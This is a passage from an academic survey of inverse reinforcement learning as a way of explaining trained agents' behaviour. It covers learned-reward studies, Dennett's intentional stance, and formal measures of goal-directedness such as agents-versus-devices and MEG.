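where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $d_E(s)$ and $d_N(s)$ are how often the expert and the novice visit the state. Once the novice behaves exactly like the expert, the fraction equals 1, and $f$ is the logarithm of the expert's own action probability. That is an input-output account in different units. Anything further has to come from $g$, but the discriminator's accuracy depends only on $f$. How $f$ divides into $g$ and $h$ therefore depends on the restrictions the analyst places on them, such as which inputs $g$ may use.

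### When the demonstrator is a trained network

An analyst studying a human demonstrator has only recorded behaviour to work from, but one who has a trained network can put it in any state, including states it would never reach by itself, and read off its action probabilities. Two of the three algorithms in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) apply to this second case, because they assume that the whole policy is known.

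The environment is usually a program too, so the analyst can run it from any starting point and compute the consequences of actions the agent did not take. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assume that the policy stays the same over time, and a frozen network without memory also satisfies this assumption.

The analyst can narrow down the reward further by changing the environment and collecting new demonstrations. In CoinRun, recordings from a few levels with the coin moved would narrow it down more than any number of recordings from the original levels. But a network may respond arbitrarily to inputs unlike anything in its training, and fitting a reward to those responses could obscure a pattern that holds elsewhere. The analyst may also know how the environment works without knowing what the agent has learned about it. An agent might push against a new wall because it does not value the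 coin, or because it has not learned what walls do. An analyst who uses a standard planner assumes that the agent knows the environment's rules, and so would attribute the behaviour to the reward in either case.

### Explaining a text summariser

Xie and colleagues made an early attempt to explain a trained model this way. Their expert was a network that wrote summaries of news articles one word at a time. Its training reward included ROUGE, a family of scores that measure how much a summary overlaps with one written by a person. They used adversarial IRL to train a novice with the same architecture, then gave the expert's summaries to the trained discriminator and recorded the reward it assigned to each word.

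Xie and colleagues looked for patterns in the rewards using *normalised mutual information*, which is 0 when two quantities are independent and approaches 1 as each better predicts the other. A word's reward scored 0.42 with its frequency in the expert's summaries, 0.24 with its length in letters, and 0.20 with its part of speech. The possessive wh-pronoun ("whose") had the highest average reward of any part of speech. They concluded that the model favours pronouns over nouns and that word length influences its decisions slightly more than part of speech does.

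The numbers do not fully support these conclusions. Mutual information has no sign, so 0.42 could mean that the reward favoured common words or that it favoured rare ones. Length, frequency and part of speech are also closely related in English, since many of the most common words are short pronouns and articles. The dependence of 0.24 on length could therefore come entirely from part of speech or frequency. To test whether length itself matters, an analyst could give the discriminator pairs of words that differ in length but match in frequency and part of speech.

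The novice scored well below the expert, which is a further reason for caution. It scored 14.21 against the expert's 42.80 on ROUGE-1, which counts overlapping single words, and 8.23 against 19.12 on ROUGE-2, which counts overlapping word pairs. Xie and colleagues say that IRL methods usually reproduce an expert about this well. They regard the difficulty of training as a limitation, but think the benefits outweigh it.

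The novice may score low because the inferred reward is wrong or because the novice failed to learn how to earn it. Comparing the total inferred reward for the expert's and novice's summaries can distinguish the two. If the expert's summaries earn more, the reward may be sound and the novice poorly trained. If the novice's earn more, the reward ranks bad summaries above the expert's and cannot explain why the expert writes as it does. Xie and colleagues do not report this comparison. ROUGE is also an indirect measure here because it compares the novice's summaries with human-written ones, while an explanation of the expert should be judged by whether the novice makes the *expert's* choices.

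Even if the novice was merely undertrained, the gap affects what the reward means. In the formula for an ideal discriminator, $f$ depends partly on how much more often the expert reaches a state than the novice does. With a poor novice, that ratio can be far from 1. A high reward for "whose" might therefore arise because the novice seldom produced sentences where the word would fit, rather than because the expert especially prefers it. The study shows that analysts can extract statistics from an inferred reward, but it does not show that those statistics explain the summariser.

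### Looking inside a learned reward

The reward inferred for the summariser was a pair of neural networks, so Xie and colleagues had to summarise it with statistics. When an inferred reward is also an opaque network, an analyst still has to interpret it.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, tried to interpret reward networks with saliency maps. They trained the networks on the true rewards of transitions from an expert policy, which should be easier than inferring rewards from behaviour, as IRL does. In one environment, the agent moved around a small grid to a goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The true reward was 1 if the agent had just covered a goal block and 0 otherwise. Computing it requires the goal's position before the move and the agent's position after it, but the gradient map showed that the network used almost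 no information from before the move.

Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had instead learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible after the move and 1 if none is. This rule gives the correct answers in the original environment, because the agent hides the goal when it arrives. They tested the guess on made-up transitions. When they removed the goal, the network gave a reward of about 1. When they added a second goal and the agent reached one of the two, the network gave about 0, and with many goals its output was strongly negative. They used saliency to form the hypothesis and altered inputs to confirm it, as Atrey and colleagues recommended for policies.

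Yet policies trained on this mistaken reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true one, even in a version with two goals. The reward values were wrong, but they still made reaching a goal the better choice. Michaud and colleagues point out that the policy would fail if the environment contained an object that destroyed the goals, since the learned reward would lead the agent to that object.

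They found a similar mismatch in Atari games, where the less accurate learned reward produced the better agent relative to one trained on the true reward. In Seaquest, the score display was the most salient part of the screen because it changes at the same moment as the reward. Removing it made the learned reward much noisier, but an agent trained on that reward still earned 540 points, against 934 for an agent trained on the true reward. In Breakout, the learned reward followed the ball and remained accurate without the score display, but an agent trained on it earned 90.1 points, against 258.5 for an agent trained on the true reward.

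Saliency measures changes in the reward's output, which may have no effect on behaviour. Doubling every reward leaves the optimal actions the same, for example, while a tiny change that reverses the order of the two best states can redirect the agent. To predict the agent's behaviour from a saliency map of the reward, a reader still has to work out which changes affect the planner's choice of actions.

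*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) explains a learned reward by comparing short stretches of behaviour. Each explanation shows what the agent did from some state, an alternative sequence of actions from the same state, and the average reward of each. If a car receives 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, a reader may guess that the reward penalises swerving. The algorithms search for alternatives that are similar to the original but differ clearly in reward, among other criteria.

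Wehner and colleagues used IRL to explain a trained agent's behaviour. They trained a policy to rescue people from a burning building in a grid world, and applied adversarial IRL to 1,000 of its runs. To measure how informative the comparisons were, they described 800 of them using 46 hand-made features, gave these descriptions to a second neural network, and asked it to predict the rewards of unseen stretches of behaviour. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the learned reward, so they explained at most about 36% of the variance. Comparisons from the search algorithms were more informative than random ones.

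Wehner and colleagues suggest several reasons for the shortfall, including too few examples, information lost in the features, and a noisy reward that often gave different values to apparently similar situations. They used one reward, one environment and no human readers. Their use of correlation as a measure is also a problem. Correlation doesn't change when rewards are rescaled or a constant is added to all of them, but it is sensitive to shaping, so a reader could predict the agent's behaviour correctly and still score poorly on its rewards.

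### Rewards written as code

A more direct solution is to search only among rewards that people can read. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to write reward functions as Python programs. The model writes an initial set of programs from examples of expert demonstrations and random behaviour. Each program's fitness score, based on the adversarial discriminator, is high when the program gives large rewards to the expert's states and small ones to the others. The language model then revises the better programs using examples of states they scored incorrectly, and the search keeps the best results. An optional step trains an agent on the best program and adds the agent's behaviour to the negative examples, which can expose loopholes.

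Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on 20 levels of BabyAI, a grid world where an agent follows written instructions such as "go to the red ball". With eight expert demonstrations per level, GRACE inferred reward programs that perfectly separated the expert's successful states from the rest in test data. They then trained new agents on the inferred rewards and compared them with agents trained on the true reward and with GAIL, an adversarial imitation method that had 2,000 demonstrations per level. The table gives success rates for four levels and for a single reward covering many tasks.

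| Task | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open two doors in order | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Go to a door | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| Open the door that matches the key | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Swap two balls between rooms | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multi-task | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

Training on GRACE's reward programs could work better than training on the true reward because the programs often give partial credit, such as a bonus for getting closer to the target, while the true reward comes only at the end. This partial credit helps with training, but it can make the program a less accurate explanation, since getting closer may not be one of the demonstrator's goals.

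GRACE also produced rewards for simulated walking robots and for tasks in the Android clock app. On the most complex robot, a humanoid, it did worse than GAIL and standard adversarial IRL, with a return of about 5,800 to 5,900 compared with 6,500 for the other two. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model had trouble with the long lists of numbers describing the robot's state. They add that code is poorly suited to images, where even "navigate to the cat" requires a program that can recognise a cat.

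A reader can find errors in a reward program without running it, which is an advantage over a network. One program for setting a timer gives full reward as soon as the right digits are on the screen, whether or not the timer is running. In the two-door level, GRACE often produced a reward that ignored the order of the doors, and in the ball-swapping level it sometimes produced one that rewarded picking up and dropping both balls anywhere. Each of these errors is clear from the code, and Sapora and colleagues say that a suitable negative example easily fixes them.

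These results are about recovering tasks, though. The BabyAI demonstrations came from a scripted solver that follows the instruction, and the Android ones came from people using the app. The language model's knowledge of what programmers usually reward helps a lot when the demonstrator performs the expected task, but it could mislead the model about an agent like the one in CoinRun. Given recordings from the original levels, a language model might well write a reward for touching the coin. That program would be short and readable, and it would separate the agent's successes from random play, but it would be wrong about what the agent does when the coin moves.

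## The intentional-stance argument for reward explanations

A reward function that people can read may still explain an agent no better than a decision tree that predicts the same actions. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) gave the best-known argument for preferring explanations based on goals. He claimed that treating certain systems as rational agents reveals regularities in their behaviour that other descriptions miss. His examples are mostly people, animals and simple machines, so applying the argument to a reward inferred from a trained network takes extra steps.

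### Three ways to predict a system

Dennett describes three strategies for prediction, which he calls stances. An observer taking the *physical stance* works out what a system is made of and applies the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. An observer taking the *design stance* ignores the physical details and assumes that the system will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But predicting what the clock will do after someone pumps it full of liquid helium requires the physical stance.

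An observer who takes the *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent. The observer works out which beliefs the system ought to have, given its situation and purpose, then which desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. For example, an opponent who knows nothing about a chess computer's program can expect it to leave a knight alone if taking it would lead to the loss of a rook. Such predictions are often inexact, but they still help by narrowing down the likely moves. A typical chess position allows many legal moves, and Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen have any merit.

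Dennett calls a system an *intentional system* if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in quantity, and he holds that being one is all there is to having beliefs and desires. *Intentional Systems Theory* (Dennett, 2007) keeps almost the same definition, under which an intentional system is anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance". The definition includes clams and thermostats but excludes a lectern. We could predict that a lectern will stay put by saying that it wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes that it is already there, but we knew beforehand that it would stay put and chose the desire to match. The reward that Hubinger and colleagues wrote for a bottle cap is uninformative for the same reason.

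### Desire, belief and rationality in inverse reinforcement learning

Each part of the intentional stance has a counterpart in IRL.

| Intentional stance | IRL | In the three-cell corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | Reward function | 1 for entering cell 3 |
| Belief | Assumed model of the environment | Moving right from cell 2 leads to cell 3 |
| Rationality | Planner | The agent usually takes the action with the higher value |

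The intentional stance predicts behaviour from beliefs and desires, assuming the agent is rational. IRL infers the desires from behaviour, so it has to hold beliefs and rationality fixed. Dennett advises starting from perfect rationality and revising downwards as needed, and an analyst does much the same by lowering $\beta$ for a Boltzmann-rational planner.

The match is looser for desires. Dennett's basic rule is to attribute the desires that a system ought to have, which for people include survival, food and comfort. The nearest equivalent for a trained agent is its training reward. In CoinRun, the rule would attribute a desire for the coin, and its predictions would fail once the coin was moved. But Dennett also says that a system really believes whatever the most predictive interpretation attributes to it. If we apply this test to desires, a reward for moving right describes the CoinRun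 agent better than a reward for the coin, regardless of what its designers intended.

Dennett's rule for beliefs is to attribute the relevant truths that the system's experience has made available. A standard IRL planner instead assumes that the agent knows the analyst's whole model of the environment, so it would treat pushing against an unfamiliar wall as evidence that the agent does not value the coin. Under Dennett's rule that would be weak evidence at most, since the agent has had no chance to learn what such walls do. An analyst who takes the intentional stance therefore needs to know what the agent could have learned, as well as how the environment works.

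### The argument and its idea of cost

Applied to trained agents, the argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation is better if it predicts more of a system's behaviour, in more situations, at a lower cost to the person using it.
2. For some systems, a goal does this better than any listing of reactions.
3. People already understand one another through goals, so they can use such an explanation with little training.
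4. For those systems, a reward function is therefore the better explanation.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, measures descriptions by their length in bits. He shows pictures made of ten rows of ninety dots, produced by a program that prints five black bars and then adds random noise. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. On his account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone has thought of it. "Five black bars, with these exceptions" is such a description when there are few exceptions. If the noise flips 1% of the dots, an ideal code needs about 73 bits to list them. If it flips 25%, the list takes about 730 bits, and at 50% it takes all 900, so mentioning the bars saves no bits.

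The effort of using a description depends on both its length and how hard it is to work out predictions from it. Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot. One uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, while the other uses a complicated pattern that is right more often. The first may get just as rich, because easier calculations leave time for more bets.

A decision tree may be much longer than a reward function, but it spares the user the planning that Hüyük and colleagues objected to. Dennett's bit count would not reflect this advantage, because it measures only length. Which account better meets the requirement of low effort therefore depends on who is making the predictions and how much computing they can do.

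Another problem is that Dennett compares goals with physical descriptions. One of his examples comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one rule about their neighbours. A large enough arrangement of cells could work as a computer and play chess. Someone who recognised it as a chess player could predict its future by looking for good moves, whereas the physical stance would require calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. But for the CoinRun agent, the alternative to an inferred reward is an input-output account, such as a decision tree, which already leaves out the physical details. To show that a goal is also a better explanation than a decision tree, we would have to compare those two directly, for example by asking how probable the behaviour is under each.

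### A thermostat, a stone and a Go network

A thermostat closes a switch when the temperature falls below 20°C. Explaining this by a goal of keeping the room at 20°C is no shorter than stating the rule, and it can give worse predictions. If an electrician connects the switch to a cooler instead of a heater, a device that wanted a warm room and knew about the new wiring would stop closing the switch in the cold. The thermostat still closes it and makes the room colder. We could say that it falsely believes it is still connected to a heater, but it has no way to correct that belief, so the attribution adds nothing to the rule.

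Dennett concedes that little about such a device ties it to heat, since the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines improving it with an eye that can detect shivering people, and enough knowledge of geography to conclude that it is somewhere cold when it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. The improved device also chooses its own fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. A list of its reactions would be long and would not show why buying fuel belongs with checking for draughts. The goal of keeping the room warm connects them, and could also be used to predict reactions nobody has observed yet.

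In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett makes this a requirement, the *unity condition*. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours, but wanting food does. A simple thermostat fails the condition because one mechanism accounts for everything it does. To apply the condition to a trained agent, one could check whether it reaches the same outcome by different routes. The agent in the original corridor only ever moves right, so attributing a goal to it does not unify different behaviours.

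A stone rolling downhill might seem to want to reach the lowest ground. Suppose that it comes to rest in a shallow hollow with a deep valley just beyond the rim. A reward for being low, combined with an ordinary planner, predicts that the stone will climb over the rim. The analyst can avoid this mistake by setting the discount factor to zero, so that only the next step counts. The Bellman equation then reduces to

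$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s')\right]$$

and the best move from any position is simply the one with the highest immediate reward. The prediction is now correct, but the reward has become a list of preferred moves for each position. It is the rule "roll down the slope" in different words. Talk of goals can still be handy in such cases. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into a worse one, which explained where to put a conductor to protect a water pump. Dennett admits that his examples mix serious attributions with useful metaphors.

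Goals are more promising for a network that plays Go. Suppose it takes a board position and gives a probability for every move, without searching through continuations. The board has 361 intersections, each empty, black or white, so there are about $10^{172}$ arrangements, though the rules forbid some of them. Nobody could list the network's response to each one, but being told that it plays to win can help a strong player predict its moves. The goal also has consequences that are easy to check. An agent that plays to win will give up a few points for safety when it is well ahead, while one that plays for the largest margin will not.

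The argument is about predicting behaviour, so it does not require the network to search. But the lack of search affects where the predictions are likely to fail. The chess computer left the knight alone because it worked through a line of play that would lose it a rook. The Go network never works through such a line, and relies on what it has learned about similar positions. In a *ladder*, for example, one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board, and a single stone far away can decide the outcome. If the network has not learned to take account of that stone, it will start ladders that cannot work. A description of the patterns it has learned would then predict its mistakes better than the goal of winning would.

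The right description also depends on how the network was trained. If it learned by copying expert players, it may be better to describe it as playing the move an expert would choose than as playing to win. The two descriptions imply different moves in any position where experts habitually go wrong.

The Go network also shows a limit to the claim that people already understand goals. As in chess, a beginner can understand the goal and still be unable to predict the next move. A familiar kind of explanation can also be inaccurate. Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with astrology, which is popular but doesn't work. When we explain people by their goals, we rely on a lot of background knowledge about what people usually want. Someone who hears that an agent values coins may assume that it would turn back for one it had missed, though the inferred reward might not imply this.

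### Do explanations of machine decisions give reasons?

Zerilli (2020), in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, uses the intentional stance to defend current methods of explaining neural networks. Critics complain that these methods produce simplified accounts that do not reflect how the network computes its output. Zerilli is concerned with people who need to judge whether an automated decision was justified, such as a prisoner refused parole. He argues that an explanation is often sufficient for this purpose if it has an intentional structure, presenting the decision as the result of something like beliefs and desires, and tracks the system's behaviour well enough to predict its output on new inputs much better than chance.

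Zerilli argues, in part, that we should hold machines to the same standards as the people they replace, unless there is a reason not to. If a council bans tall buildings, we ask which considerations persuaded its members rather than asking for scans of their brains. Zerilli also defends the two features of intentional explanations on their own merits. Such explanations are brief enough to understand, and their predictions let us check that the factors they cite were really at work. Prediction alone would not be enough, since someone could simulate a system perfectly and still not understand why it did anything.

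One of Zerilli's examples is a network that distinguished wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. He describes it as believing that snow indicates a wolf. Anyone who knows that snow is not a feature of wolves can see that the classification was unjustified, without knowing how the rest of the network works.

In this example, though, the belief provides all of the explanation. Zerilli discusses supervised systems, which learn from labelled examples, and he concedes that their desires are rather trivial. Saying that a tool that predicts reoffending wants to assign risk scores does little more than describe what it does. He contrasts this with a chess program or even a thermostat, which has a goal state that it maintains against disturbances. The beliefs he attributes to the risk tool are rules such as "if the offence is serious enough and the offender is over a certain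 age, then high risk". A decision tree represents such rules explicitly. He also accepts that explanations without intentional vocabulary may be enough if they are brief and predictive. His argument therefore supports input-output explanations at least as much as reward explanations.

To extend the intentional-stance argument to rewards, we would need to show that an agent's desires carry information that its beliefs do not. Zerilli gives the example of a parole officer who has secret ties to a prisoner. The officer's beliefs about reoffending will not predict the decision, because the officer has another motive. Zerilli thinks that machine-learning systems have no ulterior motives, so an observer can take their aims for granted. The CoinRun agent had no ulterior motive either, but an observer who assumed it had the intended aim would have been wrong. A person judging what such an agent did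 needs to know its aim, which a reward function can represent. This is a reason to want an inferred reward, but it does not guarantee that the one we have is correct.

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, denies that explanation methods reveal a model's reasons, and names Zerilli as a defender of the view that they do. Graff considers two families of theories about reason explanations. According to causal or dispositional theories, an agent's reasons depend on states that cause its actions or dispose it to act. But a person who acts for a reason also has a normative attitude, such as taking a fact to count in favour of the action. It is unclear how a black-box model's states could provide such an attitude. For example, the snow caused the network to answer "wolf", but that does not mean the network regarded snow as a good reason for the answer.

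According to interpretative theories, a reason explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective. The explainer must be able to say accurately why the decision seemed worth making, and must assume that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff argues that black-box models and the methods for explaining them do not meet these conditions, that causal explanations would be more appropriate, and that talk of reasons may lead users to rely on a system too much.

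Zerilli has a reply to the point about attitudes, because he does not claim that machines literally have beliefs and desires. He uses the words for whatever plays the same role in predicting a machine's behaviour. He wants information that lets a person assess the decision, and the fact about snow provides it whether or not the network had any attitude towards snow. This is a good reply, but it leaves little need for intentional vocabulary in this case. "The answer depended on the snow" is just as informative as "it believed that snow indicates a wolf", and less likely to mislead.

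An inferred reward can answer some of the questions that interpretative theorists ask. If we want to know why an agent turned left, the answer may be that the path leads round to the coin. But the reward doesn't explain why the agent wants the coin. Dennett points out that explanations of people also stop somewhere, usually at desires for things like comfort or survival. However, we understand why someone would want to be comfortable, and we can't make sense of the CoinRun agent's apparent desire to move right in the same way. Graff therefore seems to be right that a reward is not a reason in the full sense, though an explanation can predict a detour without giving such a reason.

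### Acting as if and acting because

To say that an agent acts *as if* it were maximising a reward $R$ is to read the reward instrumentally, as a description of the agent's behaviour only. To say that it acts *because* it values $R$ is to read the reward realistically and attribute a represented goal to the agent.

Dennett makes a similar distinction about people. He considers it beyond serious doubt that intentional descriptions capture an objective pattern in people's behaviour. He is less sure that a roughly matching pattern in the brain produces that behaviour. He thinks some version of this second claim will probably turn out to be true, but that the reasons for believing it are not overwhelming. His main reason is that a finite brain cannot store a separate response for every situation, so it must have some compact, general way of producing responses. The same argument could apply to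 a Go network, but the compact structure inside it need not be a goal.

To show that the two claims are independent, Dennett returns to the pictures of black bars. He makes similar pictures by a different process, which scatters dots around five centres and then repeatedly picks a small window and gives all its dots the majority colour. The clumps gradually sharpen into bars, although no step specifies where a bar should begin or end. But when the program prints bars and adds noise, the edges are nearly always in exactly the right place, while the sharpening process more often puts them a dot or so to one side. An agent's errors may likewise contain clues about what produces its behaviour, so an analyst should examine them before dismissing them as noise.

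A purely instrumental reading is enough for some purposes. *Understanding the Unforeseen via the Intentional Stance* (Stacy, Gabaldon and colleagues, 2022) applies Dennett's idea to simulated agents trained by reinforcement learning. In one task, an agent needs a knife to kill and eat a chicken, but another animal will eat the chicken first if it sees the agent pick up the knife. The successful agent gets rid of the animal before turning to the chicken. An observer can interpret this sequence as removing a rival. Stacy and colleagues note that an agent may be unaware of the rationale for its behaviour, since it can learn the behaviour instead of planning it.

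The instrumental reading can also support some causal claims. Dennett's example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window, which would draw a larger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. What people take the sign to mean predicts the size of the crowd better than its colour or typeface does, and he counts this as discovering a cause. By the same standard, if a reward correctly predicts where an agent will go when the coin moves, we learn something about what causes its behaviour, but not which part of the network to change to make the agent behave differently.

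The instrumental reading can therefore help with three of the four purposes of an explanation: predicting actions in new states, predicting them after the environment changes, and giving people a usable summary. Predicting actions after the environment changes requires the analyst to have tested the reward on similar changes, because the reading gives no other grounds for expecting the pattern to continue. Only the realist reading serves the fourth purpose, identifying an internal cause. If the realist reading is true, it also gives a reason to expect the agent to keep pursuing its goal in new situations, provided that the network can still detect that goal.

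Evidence for the realist reading has to come from inside the network. For instance, an analyst could alter the activity that seems to encode the coin's position and see whether the agent heads for the newly encoded position. Finding something that looks like a goal isn't enough, as the CoinRun critic's misleading estimates showed. Dennett accepts that two rival interpretations of a system may be about equally good. On the instrumental reading, an analyst can use whichever is more convenient, but a realist has to show which, if either, corresponds to something in the network.

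## Formal tests of when a reward describes behaviour better than an input-output rule

Every policy, like the bottle cap in Hubinger and colleagues' example, maximises a reward that is 1 for doing what the policy would do and 0 for anything else. In the corridor, this *trivial reward* is 1 for moving right in cell 1 or cell 2 and 0 for moving left. We could also write one for an agent that always moves left and never gets the coin. A perfect fit between a reward and an agent's behaviour is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the agent has a goal.

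The trivial reward is also no shorter than the policy. Suppose an agent can be in 24 situations and has four possible actions in each. Its policy takes 48 bits to write down, two for each situation. The trivial reward also takes 48 bits, because it has to specify which action earns the 1 in each situation. Specifying which of four possible destinations is rewarded takes only 2 bits. A reward explains more than the policy only if it is shorter or predicts actions that nobody has observed yet.

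*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) notes that any measure of goal-directedness needs a way to exclude rewards tailored to one policy. An analyst can penalise complicated rewards, or consider only rewards that depend on outcomes, such as the states the agent reaches, and not on its actions.

### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn Dennett's contrast between stances into a calculation. They call a system an *agent* when we describe it by the reward it optimises, a narrower sense than is usual in reinforcement learning, and a *device* when we describe it by an input-output rule. Any system can be described either way, and the calculation gives the probability an observer should assign to each description after watching the system act.

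The observer starts with a collection of possible input-output rules and gives each rule $d$ a prior weight $w_d$. The probability of the observed actions $y$, given the inputs $x$, is the weighted average over all the rules:

$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d\, d(y \mid x)$$

The observer then does the same for a collection of goals. For each goal $u$, the observer works out the best actions in every situation and assumes that the system takes one of them with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other action with probability $\varepsilon$. Since the error rate $\varepsilon$ is unknown, the observer averages over all values from 0 to 1 to get $\pi_u$, and then averages over the goals:

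$$M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(y \mid x)$$

If both kinds of description are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose the only candidate goal in the corridor is reaching cell 3, and the devices have a separate probability of moving right in each cell, with every value equally likely beforehand. If the system moves right in both cells on each of $N$ runs, the formulas in the paper give $M_g = 1/(2N+1)$ and $M_d = 1/(N+1)^2$. After ten runs these are 1/21 and 1/121, so the probability that the system is an agent is 85%. The goal description fits better because a single error rate covers both cells, while the device description has a separate probability to estimate for each cell.

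If we replace those devices with simpler ones that move right with the same probability in every cell, $M_d$ becomes $1/(2N+1)$, the same as $M_g$. The probability that the system is an agent then falls to 50%, even though its behaviour has not changed.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that an experimenter could steer around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the candidate goals. A device's action could depend on its previous action and on what was in the cell directly in front of it, which makes 24 possible contexts and $4^{24}$, or about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$, deterministic rules. The table gives the negative log likelihood of each path, $-\ln M_d$ for devices and $-\ln M_g$ for agents, where a lower number means a better fit.

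| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Heading straight for the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaching the blue balloon by a slow route | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Following the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Changing course from one balloon to another, if goals can switch | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| The same path, if goals cannot switch | 64.49 | 92.14 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

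A difference of $g$ between the columns means odds of $e^g$ to 1. For the straight path to the magenta balloon, the difference is 6.85, so the odds are about 940 to 1 in favour of the agent description. The slow route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the agent description was still more probable. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon was hard to reach, which outweighed the detours.

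On the random path, guessing each of the four moves with equal probability gives a negative log-likelihood of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ per step, or 138.6 for 100 steps, which is better than either description achieved. Yet Bayes' rule gives a 92% probability that the system is a device, because the method compares only two descriptions. Including random guessing as a third would avoid this problem.

### How the candidates affect the result

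For the path that changes course, the result depends heavily on which candidates the observer considers. If each goal lasts for the whole path, the device description wins by 27.7. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$, following earlier work which found that people often interpret others as changing their minds, the agent description won by 34.2. But they did not allow devices to switch rules in the same way, so some of this advantage may come from allowing switches at all.

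The number of candidates matters too. With equal weights, the penalty for choosing one of four goals is $\ln 4$, or 1.4, while the penalty for choosing one of the $4^{24}$ complete rules would be 33.3. The devices' actual penalty is smaller because the calculation counts only the contexts that the system enters. Circling involves few contexts, for example, so the penalty for its device description is only 18.01.

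Both collections also leave out obvious candidates. None of the goals concerns walls, so the agent description could not include "it wants to avoid walls", which Orseau and colleagues mention as a tempting description of the wall-follower. The devices could respond only to the cell in front of them, while the calculation for each goal used the whole map. A decision tree that could test the direction of the magenta balloon, like the corridor tree that tests the coin's position, might predict the straight path as well as the goal did. The result for that path therefore shows that a goal predicts better than rules limited to the cell in front, but not that it predicts better than input-output rules in general.

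Orseau and colleagues consider including every computable rule in the collection of devices. Each rule gets a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its program's length in bits. The devices then include programs that store a goal and plan how to achieve it. If the planning part takes 1,000 bits, the device description can never be more than about 1,000 bits worse than the agent description, however long we watch. The evidence for an agent therefore has an upper limit, which depends on how long a planning program is in the chosen programming language.

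One way to weaken this limit is to give less weight to programs that take a long time to run. But the observer works out the agent's best actions before the comparison begins, so the agent description is not penalised for the time spent planning. If only devices are penalised for computation, everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by reducing the weight of each goal, for example from $2^{-\ell}$ to $2^{-2\ell}$, but they do not derive this figure. It therefore remains open how to count the effort of planning, which Hüyük and colleagues considered a drawback of reward explanations.

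### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues avoid having to choose a collection of rival rules. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), compares the predictions from a reward with random guessing. For every average return that a policy could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a model of how an agent with that reward might behave at each level of competence. In a Markov decision process, these models are the policies of a maximum-entropy planner with different values of $\beta$. The score uses whichever value predicts the agent's policy $\pi$ best:

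$$\mathrm{MEG}_R(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\ln \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of available actions, and $\pi_\beta$ is the planner's policy for the reward $R$. The first logarithm measures how well the reward predicts each action, and the second is the score for random guessing.

Take a mouse that finds cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 90% of the time. The reward is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. If the model goes towards the cheese with probability $p$, it scores

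$$0.9 \ln p + 0.1 \ln(1-p) + \ln 2$$

This is highest at $p = 0.9$, which corresponds to $\beta = \ln 3$. The first two terms then sum to −0.325, the negative of the entropy of the mouse's choice, so the score is 0.693 − 0.325 ≈ 0.37 *nats*, the unit of information for natural logarithms. A mouse that always takes the cheese scores 0.69, one that takes it 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

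A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37, because $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because reliably missing the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than reliably getting it, but they note that one could make such scores negative. Doubling the reward doesn't change the score, because the best $\beta$ halves. If $\beta$ were fixed, the mouse would appear more goal-directed towards the doubled reward.

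MEG compares a model with random guessing, which limits what we can learn from it about input-output rules. No model can score more on a decision than $\ln |A|$ minus the entropy of the agent's own choice, and a completely accurate rule reaches that maximum. For example, "go towards the cheese 90% of the time" also scores 0.37. On familiar behaviour, a reward can match the score of a completely accurate rule but can't exceed it. The reward can only be better by being shorter or by predicting better in new conditions, and MEG doesn't measure either of these.

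### Which rewards MEG considers

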